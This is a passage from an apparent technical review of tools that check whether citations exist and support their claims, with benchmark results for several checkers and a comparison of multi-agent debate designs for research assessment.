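| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 0.916 | 0.161 |
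| GPT-5.1, no tools | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 agent with database search | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with bibtex-updater | 0.990 | 0.431 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then a Sonnet 4.6 agent | 0.990 | 0.037 |

DOI lookup catches little because many references have no DOI and many bad ones have a working DOI. Models without tools rely on their training data, and most tend to reject real papers published after that data ends. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, although the rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 barely changed. This bias is a serious weakness for research assessment, where the builder already tends to miss recent counter-evidence. Prompt wording also has a large effect. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter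 prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%.

The cascade's first stage, bibtex-updater, settles the references it can and passes only the uncertain ones to an agent. The cascade appears to perform best, but Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, HALLMARK, and some of the benchmark's tests mirror the tool's internal checks. They therefore treat the cascade's scores as an upper bound and leave it out of their main ranking.

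The counts also suggest that the second stage contributed less than it appears to in the table. It received 237 uncertain references, flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. The table counts the 84 undecided references as flagged, so flagging all 237 would have worked almost as well. The low false positive rate thus comes from the first stage, which searches DBLP, the source of nearly all the benchmark's correct references. On biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater left about 71% of the correct ones undecided, and the cascade's false positive rate rose to 0.189.

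### Why database access raised false alarms

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more false accusations when it could search. In runs from May 2026, its false positive rate rose from 0.127 without tools to 0.431 with them. (The 0.161 in the table comes from a rerun in September.) GPT-5.1's rate was already high without tools and rose slightly with them. Kim and colleagues found that the agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match.

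To isolate the effect of this habit, they removed the models and applied fixed rules to title searches in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. The false positive rate was 0.729 when the rule flagged any reference missing from at least one of the three, and 0.049 when it flagged only references missing from all three.

A simplified calculation shows why the gap is so large. Suppose each of the three databases lacks 35% of real papers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lacks a given paper is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, while the chance that all three lack it is 0.35³, or about 4%. Real databases are neither equally complete nor independent, but these results are close to the measured ones.

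The stricter rule lowered the detection rate from 0.835 to 0.251, because a reference that pairs a real title with false authors passes a title search. Kim and colleagues recommend combining the strict rule with a search for contradictions, so that a checker flags a reference when no source contains it or when a record it finds disagrees with the reference. bibtex-updater works this way.

Agents that check legal citations sometimes flag a correct citation as hallucinated when a database search fails to find it, and some do this much less often than others. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put errors into excerpts from US court briefs and asked agents to find them. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged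 25.0%. GPT-5 often tried other sources and confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with tools and 58.2% without them, though the errors included altered quotations and misstated rulings as well as nonexistent cases. Liu and colleagues examined its misses among invented citations, mismatched case names and altered quotations. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent reached its limit of 30 steps before verifying the citation. It wasted many steps, repeating an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of runs. Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format.

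A larger budget would help with some of this, but the verifier's record also needs a status for citations it has not finished checking, so that the judge can distinguish them from citations that passed. A better way of running the agent may also help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors than GPT-5 (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right, compared with 40.8% of GPT-5's. Only 7.4% of its tool calls were exact repeats.

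### How many flags are right

Whether a flag deserves to be believed also depends on the base rate, the share of citations that are bad to begin with. More than half of HALLMARK's references are bad. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic figure for conference papers, and the estimates of Zhao and colleagues suggest that most collections have fewer. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

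*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In a set of 10,000 citations, 200 of them bad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools would flag 183 bad citations and 1,578 good ones, based on its detection rate of 0.916 and false positive rate of 0.161. About one in ten of its flags would be correct. The cascade, with a detection rate of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037, would flag 198 bad citations and 363 good ones, so about one in three of its flags would be correct. At the cascade's biomedical rates, 0.975 for detection and 0.189 for false positives, that share would drop to about one in ten.

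Tong and colleagues' checker, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on the real-world citations in *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark that draws on hallucinated references reported in conference submissions. It flagged 378 of 467 bad citations and only 54 of 2,889 good ones. At those rates, if 2% of citations were bad, nearly half of its flags would be correct.

Even a low false positive rate creates a lot of work when bad citations are rare. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million citations from AI and computer security papers, and it flagged 2,530. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that 739 of them (29%) were invalid. The checker had wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in a thousand.

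Many available tools are far less precise than that. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good ones but missed 15 bad ones. A common cause of these errors was that the tools misread references in PDF files. A debate system can avoid that problem if the builder submits the title, authors and other details as separate fields.

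The share of a builder's own references that are bad could be much higher or lower than 2%. If the builder writes them from memory and 30% are bad, well within the range Naser measured, about 71% of Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct. If the builder copies them from database records, nearly every flag could be a false alarm. The verifier should therefore have information on how the builder obtained each reference, and the judge should not count a flag against the claim until someone has checked the matching record, or the searches that failed to find one.

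### Does a wrong venue make a citation hallucinated?

All of these rates depend on what counts as a bad citation, which has no agreed definition. For example, a reference might have the right title and authors but name ICML, a machine learning conference, when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, and a reader could still find the paper.

According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions would not count this as hallucinated. They use the word only for references where no document with a similar title exists, and they also exclude swapped author lists. ICLR's account of its 2026 review process groups nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on language processing, made hallucinated references a ground for rejection in 2026 without defining them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, counts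 a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches find no valid record and the reference contains demonstrably false details.

The best-scoring checker depends on whether flagging a real but inaccurately described work counts as correct. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types involve such works, for example with the wrong venue or an incomplete author list, and they make up about a quarter of its bad references. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 configurations on HALLMARK's test set with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. When flagging these four types counts as correct, the cascade scores 0.941 and bibtex-updater 0.738. When it counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater scores 0.688 and the cascade 0.668, because the cascade flags nearly all such references. Kim and colleagues class a correct title with swapped authors as a fabrication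 but ICML does not, so the division between fabricated and inaccurately described works is itself open to dispute.

A conference that rejects papers over hallucinated references has good reason to define them narrowly. A verifier in a debate system has less need for a single label. A paper cited with the wrong venue can still support the claim, so the verifier can report which field is wrong and whether it has found the real source, and the builder can then correct the reference.

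Such repairs are often possible. Tong and colleagues examined 423 hallucinated citations from *CiteAudit* and could trace 252 of them to one real work each. In 185 of those, only the author names were wrong. Their checker succeeded 74.7% of the time at detecting a bad citation and then either naming the right source or determining that there was none. The main danger is that a checker will replace an invented reference with a real paper that only looks similar. That paper would pass any later existence check, even though the builder's evidence never came from it.

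## The verifier's second check: does the cited work support the claim?

After confirming that a cited paper exists, the verifier has to decide whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. A passage supports a sentence if someone who accepts the passage has enough reason to accept everything in the sentence. A supported sentence can still be false if the passage comes from a flawed study, and the passage cited for a true sentence may not support it.

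*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) distinguishes checking a citation, which involves only the cited source, from fact-checking, which involves all the available evidence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how different the two tasks are by applying a support checker to PubMedQA, a set of medical studies labelled by whether the conclusion was yes or no. The checker's verdicts agreed with the labels hardly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

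### Why the same topic is not enough

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum of terms. The sentence cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. The textbook is about the right subject, but it contradicts the sentence.

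Embedding similarity, which VerifyAgent uses to find duplicate papers, is poorly suited to catching such errors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two nearly identical sentences about research grants whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one raises the similarity to 0.98. Similarity can help find citations to unrelated papers, but it can't show whether a passage on the same topic supports the claim.

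### Classifiers and language models as checkers

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier, usually much smaller than a chat model, that compares two texts called the premise and the hypothesis. It estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or be neutral towards it, as three probabilities that add up to 1. In a support check, the passage is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. For example, the passage "Debate between copies of one model raised accuracy on six question sets" entails the claim "Debate can raise accuracy" and contradicts "Debate has never raised accuracy." It is neutral towards "Debate beats majority voting," because it does not mention voting.

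Many NLI models judge one sentence at a time, so a program has to combine their results, and a bad rule for combining them can make the overall verdict wrong. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared an NLI model with three small language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The NLI model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.32, while the language models had scores of 0.64 to 0.79.

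Their rule combined the entailment and contradiction probabilities from five sentences and ignored the neutral probabilities. For one claim with insufficient evidence, 97% of the probability was neutral, but entailment made up 55% of the remaining 3%, which was enough for a verdict of "support". They had tuned the rule only on claims that the evidence either supported or contradicted, so the tuning could not reveal this problem. On the part of the benchmark with only such claims, the NLI model was about as accurate as the language models (74% versus 70% to 78%).

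Other results for NLI are mixed. In *Peerify* (2026), off-the-shelf entailment models stayed below 0.24 macro-F1 on claims from peer reviews. But *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on whole documents matched or beat language models at scoring claims in generated biographies, with far less computation.

A language model checker receives the claim, the passage and written instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. It can combine information from several sentences, and the instructions can direct it to check numbers, conditions and comparisons. But it is often too strict. Leung and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on 624 citations, many attached to claims with deliberate errors. The models rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error,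 but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 with overlapping confidence intervals, so the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not reliably better than the cheap ones.

### Finding the right passage

A checker needs the right passage, which is harder to find in a full paper than in an abstract. RefVerifier, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, ranked the relevant evidence among its top three passages for 98% of claims when searching abstracts and 68% when searching full papers. When Mocan and colleagues supplied the right passages, its verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with abstracts, but only 72% of the time on citations from real biomedical papers. On a sample of 100 of those citations, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% when an automatic search supplied the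 passages.

In these figures, "partially supported" counts as "supported". If it counts as "not enough information" instead, the 91% falls to 65% and the 72% falls to 32%. Splitting a claim into sub-claims should leave fewer partially supported statements to classify.

RefVerifier obtained the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references. Researchers who tried the tool reported that it sometimes read only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and then returned "not supported". As with existence checks, the verifier needs a separate status for sources it could not read in full.

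### Five checkers, one set of citations

The measured share of unsupported citations also depends heavily on the checker. Goo and colleagues had four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answer research questions, either without retrieval or with the published prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. They gave the citations to five checkers, which rated between about 3% and 18% of them unsupported. Part of that range comes from differences between the systems, since the 3% is for models without retrieval. But on identical outputs, the strictest checker still rated three to six times as many citations unsupported as the most lenient one did.

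To find out how the checkers err, Goo and colleagues also ran them on 208 human-labeled claim-passage pairs from SciFact. Recall is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

| Checker | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's post-hoc judge | 0.50 | 0.92 |
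| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, a framework for evaluating retrieval-based answers | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

DeBERTa-NLI flags 97% of the bad citations (its specificity, or detection rate) and 75% of the good ones (one minus its recall, or false positive rate). Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

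That is plausible, but DeBERTa-NLI's error rates on SciFact cannot hold for the generated answers. If they did, it would have rated at least 75% of those citations unsupported, but it rated only 14% to 18% that way. SciFact is probably the harder test. Nobody labelled the generated citations by hand, so the true rate of unsupported citations is unknown.

The checkers are also more alike than they appear in the table, because much of the difference there comes from their thresholds. Among the three that give continuous scores, the chance of scoring a random supported pair above a random unsupported one was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and 0.87 for GPT-4o.

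Even so, they often flag different citations. Goo and colleagues compared these three checkers on 300 of the generated citations. Any two of them agreed on 83% to 92% of the citations, but mainly because they accepted most of them. Their agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, calculated as twice the number of citations both flagged divided by the two checkers' total flags. For example, the published percentages imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o flagged 20, and both flagged five of the same citations, which gives 2 × 5 / (13 + 20) = 0.30.

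AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI disagree partly because DeBERTa-NLI is stricter. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53 citations, including nine of the 13 that AttrScore-3B flagged. Even if the 53 had included all 13, agreement would have been only 0.39. The disagreement between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o is more worrying because they flagged similar numbers of citations but mostly different ones. Their agreement score is imprecise, though, because they flagged so few (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.50).

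Requiring two checkers to agree can introduce more errors than it corrects. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted a verdict of "support" or "contradict" only when the NLI model and a language model both gave it, and otherwise returned "not enough evidence". With Qwen3 8B as the language model, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The NLI model was a poor choice for the pair, so a better pair might do well. But Goo and colleagues point out that a vote among checkers still provides no human-labelled reference for deciding which checker is right.

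### Setting a threshold from known bad citations

Goo and colleagues use human labels to choose the threshold. The checker gives each citation a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the passage supports the claim. Take *n* citations that people have judged unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. Then flag any new citation that scores at or below the *k*-th of these, where

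*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉.

Here *α* is the share of bad citations that the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed limit on errors.

With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.10, *k* is 100 × 0.90 = 90. If the 90th-lowest score is 0.42, the verifier flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less. A new bad citation's score can fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 known scores: below the lowest, between two neighbours or above the highest. If all the positions are equally likely, the new score falls below the 90th known score in 90 of them, so the verifier has a 90% chance of catching the citation.

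Using *n* + 1 instead of *n* matters when there are few labels. In a test with 25 known bad citations and a target of 90%, the threshold set with *n* caught 85% of new bad citations, and the one set with *n* + 1 caught 92%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of known citations, so a particular threshold can do somewhat worse than the target.

The 100 positions are equally likely only if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them has the same probability. Drawing all the bad citations at random from one pool would ensure this, even if the checker is inaccurate.

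The assumption failed when Goo and colleagues tried a different kind of bad citation. They had set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the right paper, which the checker scored at 0.20 on average. SciFact pairs its unsupported claims with passages that are on topic, and the checker scored these pairs at 0.50 on average. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of bad citations but caught only 37% of the ones from SciFact. Resetting it brought this back to 90%, but the verifier would then flag about 46% of the citations in the generated answers, compared with roughly 3% to 6% before. Goo and colleagues regard SciFact as close to the hardest case, so a real system would probably fall somewhere in between.

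Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related method that removes doubtful claims from generated answers. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the reliability of the filtered answers fell below the guaranteed level.

Goo and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold for each new system, using at least 200 of its flagged citations. But a sample of flagged citations leaves out the bad ones that the checker scored highly, which it is most likely to miss. A random sample avoids this bias but requires many labels. If 5% of citations are bad, finding 200 bad ones means labeling about 4,000 citations.

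The guarantee also covers only how many bad citations the verifier catches, not how many good ones it wrongly flags, so a verifier that flagged everything would satisfy it. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set a threshold using about 600 false answers from ChatGPT and a score that combined embedding similarity, NLI and a comparison of individual words. This method caught 94.5% of the false answers, close to the 95% target, but it also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based method would still have flagged about 78% of the correct answers at that lower catch rate.

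### Moving the citation and keeping the claim

When a citation fails the support check, a system can change either the claim or the citation. *AtomCite* (2026) gives the examples of RARR, which revises unsupported statements, and CiteFix, which repairs citations. Changing only the citation, as the builder does when it re-cites, is also called re-attribution.

Goo and colleagues repair failed citations with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. When a citation fails, BM25 ranks the other retrieved passages and the checker tests the top one. If that passage passes, the citation moves to it. Otherwise, the citation stays flagged for a person to review. In one case, a claim that certain attacks help to identify leaks of sensitive information cited a passage only about the use of sensitive data in training. BM25 found a passage on how an attack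 of this kind reveals what a model leaks, and the checker accepted it.

The second check is necessary because word overlap does not show whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. In SciFact, claims share almost as much vocabulary with the passages that refute them as with those that support them.

On 1,375 questions about research papers, BM25 ranked the correct passage first 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the best language model and 3% for a random choice. On the quarter of questions where the answer and the passage shared the fewest words, BM25 fell to 30% and the language model to 53%. Re-attribution also fails if no better passage exists. In the generated answers, most of the claims that were actually unsupported had no support in any retrieved passage.

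Re-attribution carries an extra risk in research assessment. A source that contradicts the claim is itself evidence, and replacing it with a more favourable source would hide that evidence from the judge. The builder's record should therefore keep the failed citation and the result of its check next to the new citation.

### What VerifyAgent's audit measured

In a third experiment, Eze used VerifyAgent's support check to compare the full system with a single critic that reviews the claims in one pass. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for the full system and 25.9% for the critic, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The average probability that a snippet entailed its claim was nearly the same, at 0.338 for the full system and 0.340 for the critic.

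The meaning of "hallucination" is unclear here because VerifyAgent runs two audits. One uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the snippet entails the claim. The other measures embedding similarity and flags links that score below 0.50. Eze attributes the hallucination rate to the NLI audit but gives a cut-off only for the similarity audit.

An entailment cut-off of 0.5 would not fit the results, because with an average of 0.338, at most 68% of the links could score 0.5 or higher, and at least 32% would fail. The 21.7% is therefore probably the share of links whose snippet and claim differ too much in topic. Eze cautions that low similarity does not prove that a citation is fabricated. The negated sentence about research grants shows that a citation can also score high without supporting the claim.

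The low entailment scores are hard to interpret too, because a 120-character snippet can easily leave out part of the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach an exact quote to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of them. When another model looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections Claude had read, the figure rose to 85%.

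In one answer, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote it cited included the aspirin recommendation but not when to start. The quote was about 120 characters long, the same length as a VerifyAgent snippet.

A snippet of this length can show that the abstract contains those exact words, and it can support a short statement of a finding, but not the conditions it cuts off. If the snippet doesn't support the claim, the evidence may be elsewhere in the paper. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the opening of a passage raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. It would be safer for the verifier to use the snippet to find the passage in the paper and then check the claim against the surrounding text.

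## The debate: who argues, in what order and with what evidence

After the builder compiles its record and the verifier checks it, the agents argue about what the evidence shows. The system's designer decides what instructions each agent gets, what it reads, when it speaks, what evidence it holds and which model it runs on. Motger and colleagues found 151 debate designs in the studies they surveyed, and concluded that most researchers had settled on the same few options by convention, without comparing them with the alternatives.

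### Five design choices

The agents can receive identical or opposed instructions. With identical instructions, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues, the agents disagree only if copies of the model happen to give different answers. Opposed instructions ensure that one agent looks for objections even when the model would otherwise accept the claim, but they can also create a dispute over a well-supported claim. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, from medical questions to coding, on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When they compared designs that differed in one respect on the same questions, explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often debates ended in a wrong answer. A role isn't always an opposed position, so this is only partial evidence against pairing an advocate with a sceptic.

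The next choice is whether the agents read one another. Agents that work in isolation can't copy each other's mistakes or give way to each other, but they also can't answer each other's objections. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three fairly small models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation, over two rounds. On average, two agents' answers shared 28% of their combined vocabulary when the agents worked alone and 34% to 36% when they read one another. Some of that increase may come from agents quoting one another. The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether reading one another improved the forecasts.

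If the agents read one another's arguments, they can speak in turn or all at once. Speaking in turn lets each agent reply to the latest argument, but the first speaker can anchor the others and nobody rebuts the last speaker. Speaking at once avoids both problems but delays every reply by a round. Motger and colleagues found that 42% of the designs they surveyed had agents take turns and 47% had them speak at once. The studies rarely tested whether the order mattered.

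Zargari Marandi also tried a schedule in which a judge model ranked the agents after the first round and excluded the lowest-ranked one from the second. The variance of the forecasts fell by 65% on average, compared with 36% when all three agents continued. Part of the 65% drop may simply come from having fewer forecasts. In a research assessment, this schedule could also exclude the only agent with a sound objection.

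Agents can work from the same documents or from separate ones. If they share documents, they can check one another's quotations and argue about interpretation. Separate documents cover more ground, but the outcome then depends on what the agents tell each other. Only 6% of the surveyed designs let agents draw on outside material during the debate. Yet retrieval had the largest effect of anything Pitre and colleagues varied. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

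Finally, the agents can run on the same model or on different ones. Using one model is simpler and makes it easier to attribute a result to the debate. Of the surveyed designs, 81.5% were tried this way. Different models should share fewer blind spots. Consistent with this, Pitre and colleagues found that single-model teams had more trouble recovering from errors, though they also had fewer communication failures. But when a mixed team does well, the reason may be its strongest member.

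### VerifyAgent's first experiment

VerifyAgent gives its two debating agents opposed instructions and isolates them. The Advocate looks for evidence that would move a claim from "unknown" to "supported". The Skeptic checks the supported claims for caveats, contrary results and overgeneralisation. Both run on the same model, so Eze added a guard against "role collapse", where the two agents produce much the same material.

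The guard averages the embedding vectors of each agent's claims. If the cosine similarity of the two averages exceeds 0.85, both agents run again. In the re-run, each agent receives the other's claims and an instruction not to overlap with them, so the agents are no longer isolated from each other.

Across 40 hypotheses, mean similarity was 0.852 for VerifyAgent and 0.918 for a symmetric debate in which both agents had the same prompt structure. The difference was statistically significant (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁸). VerifyAgent also marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% in the symmetric debate.

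The similarity result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The guard is meant to lower similarity, yet the mean is still at the guard's threshold. If the reported margin of ±0.009 is a standard error, as the test statistic implies, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.056, and many runs must have scored above 0.85. Eze does not report how often the guard intervened. The experiment also didn't test opposed prompts without the guard, so it can't separate the effects of the prompts from those of the guard.

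Low similarity is also different from disagreement. If the Advocate asserts that debate improves factual accuracy and the Skeptic asserts that it does not, they disagree completely, but their vectors would probably be almost identical because embeddings register negation poorly. The guard could wrongly flag this as collapse and steer both agents away from the point in dispute. Conversely, some of VerifyAgent's low similarity may come only from the agents addressing different claims, since the Advocate works on the unknown ones and the Skeptic on the supported ones.

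The share of contested claims is closer to what a user would care about, but a single critic that reviewed the claims in one pass marked 20.1% of them as contested, nearly as many as the full system. Eze tested the difference in similarity for significance but not the difference in contested claims. More importantly, nobody established which claims deserved the label, so a higher share could mean that a system finds more real problems or that it objects to more sound claims.

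One run counts in the system's favour. All the retrieved abstracts were critical of the hypothesis, and the Advocate proposed no supporting claims, even though it was instructed to look for them.

### Tool-MAD: separate evidence and new searches

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, gave the two debaters different sources instead of opposed instructions. One agent searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. A debate proceeds as follows:

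1. Each agent writes a query from the claim, retrieves three documents, and answers that they support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information.
2. Each agent reads the other's answer, keeps or rewrites its own query, retrieves documents again and gives a new answer.
3. The debate ends when the two answers agree and both score high enough on two automatic measures.
4. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides from the claim, the whole exchange and the average scores.

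In one example, the claim concerned who owns the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*. A first query about the newspaper's "ownership history" returned only part of the answer. A later query about the relationship between two companies, Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL, returned documents that set out the chain of ownership. VerifyAgent's debaters can't run such a search.

The first measure, faithfulness, is the share of statements in an answer that a language model judges to be supported by the retrieved documents. If three of an answer's four statements are supported, the answer scores 0.75 and passes the threshold of 0.7. For the second measure, answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could address. The score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the original one. Three questions with similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.71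 average 0.82, which passes the threshold of 0.8.

Neither score measures truth, since the retrieved page can be wrong. Correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones on all four benchmarks, but Jeong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the overall distribution of scores, not from how well they separated right answers from wrong. The published pseudocode also adds up each agent's scores over the rounds before it applies the thresholds. Read literally, it would pass an agent with a faithfulness of 0.4 in each of two rounds, although the text describes a separate test in each round.

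The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking benchmarks. All results are with GPT-4o-mini. MAD is a debate without retrieval, and MADKE is a debate over documents retrieved once, before the debate starts. The two same-source pairs follow the Tool-MAD procedure.

| System | Average | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |
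| MADKE | 68.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| Both agents search Wikipedia | 63.3 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Both agents search the web | 62.9 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| MAD | 52.9 | 71.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 47.0 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |

Tool-MAD beat MAD by up to 35 points but beat MADKE by only 1.0 to 5.5. Each Tool-MAD score has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. Across all 800 claims, its average lead over MADKE was 3.0 points, which is about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, so the lead could be chance. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average lead over MADKE was 17.5 points, which is much too large to be noise, but MADKE did slightly worse with that model than the model did alone.

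Most of the benefit seems to come from the mix of sources. The mixed pair beat the better same-source pair by almost eight points on average, and the same-source pairs did worse than MADKE even with debate rounds and rewritten queries. Rewriting the queries added 1.0 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks and nothing on FAVIQ. Feedback from the two scores added at most 4.5 points. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth.

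The experiments don't show that two agents have to argue to get this benefit. Two agents with the same tool often retrieve overlapping documents, so the mixed pair probably had more evidence to work with. A single agent with both tools would be the natural comparison, but the one that Jeong and colleagues tested could search only the Wikipedia collection. Live search also complicates the results. AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checks, so a web search might find the verdict itself, and Jeong and colleagues describe no filter against this. In one case, the web agent found that a police chief had recently died, so a claim that the benchmark still counted as true had become false.

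Tool-MAD and MADKE both did badly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions and the test closest to research assessment. OpenAlex replaced the web search for this test. Tool-MAD answered 29.0% of the questions correctly and MADKE 21.5%, while random guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no or maybe) would get about a third right. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice clinical questions, Tool-MAD scored 77.0% and MADKE 74.0%.

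### Panels, pairs and trees

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out machine learning research from idea to paper, with two debates along the way. Before the experiments, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist considers whether they are feasible and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. After the experiments, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist argue about the results. In each debate, a synthesizer merges the three views into one document. The second debate is much like a research assessment, except that the system is judging its own findings.

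Removing both panels lowered the average quality of the finished papers from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10 (p = 0.003). The comparison covered only ten topics, counted the best of three attempts for each, and did not include a single agent given the same amount of computation in place of the panels. Even with the panels, the system wrote a paper about a fully automatic run in which all eight methods under comparison produced results of zero.

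*DOVA* (Shen and Shen, 2026) uses two agents, a Bull that argues for a position and a Bear that argues against it. They take turns for two rounds, and each reads everything the other has argued so far. A synthesis step then lists the Bull's points that the Bear did not rebut and the Bear's concerns that the Bull did not address. The idea is that an argument deserves more weight if it survives an informed reply, but the Bear always speaks last, so the Bull never answers its final argument. The paper gives no evidence that the exchange helps. Its ablation table contains "expected" values based on an analysis of the architecture, not measurements.

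Tree-of-Debate, which Motger and colleagues describe in their survey, compares scientific papers by splitting the discussion into subtopics. Each subtopic becomes a branch of a tree, where agents refine their arguments using passages retrieved from the papers. The branches can run in parallel, and a moderator condenses the tree into a paragraph about the papers' significance and novelty. This structure would suit a claim the builder has already split into sub-claims, since arguing about one would not keep the others from being discussed. The moderator's paragraph is a weak point because it has to leave out most of what the branches produced.

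### How information gets lost between agents

A debate can fail even when the agents together hold all the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three causes: the message format can't carry the relevant information, the sender leaves it out, or the recipient misuses it.

In their example of the first, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types. In a larger version with 60 combinations of orders and products, the best possible use of the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the underlying facts gave all 60. The two Qwen3.5 models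 gave exact probabilities, so the errors did not come from inaccurate estimates.

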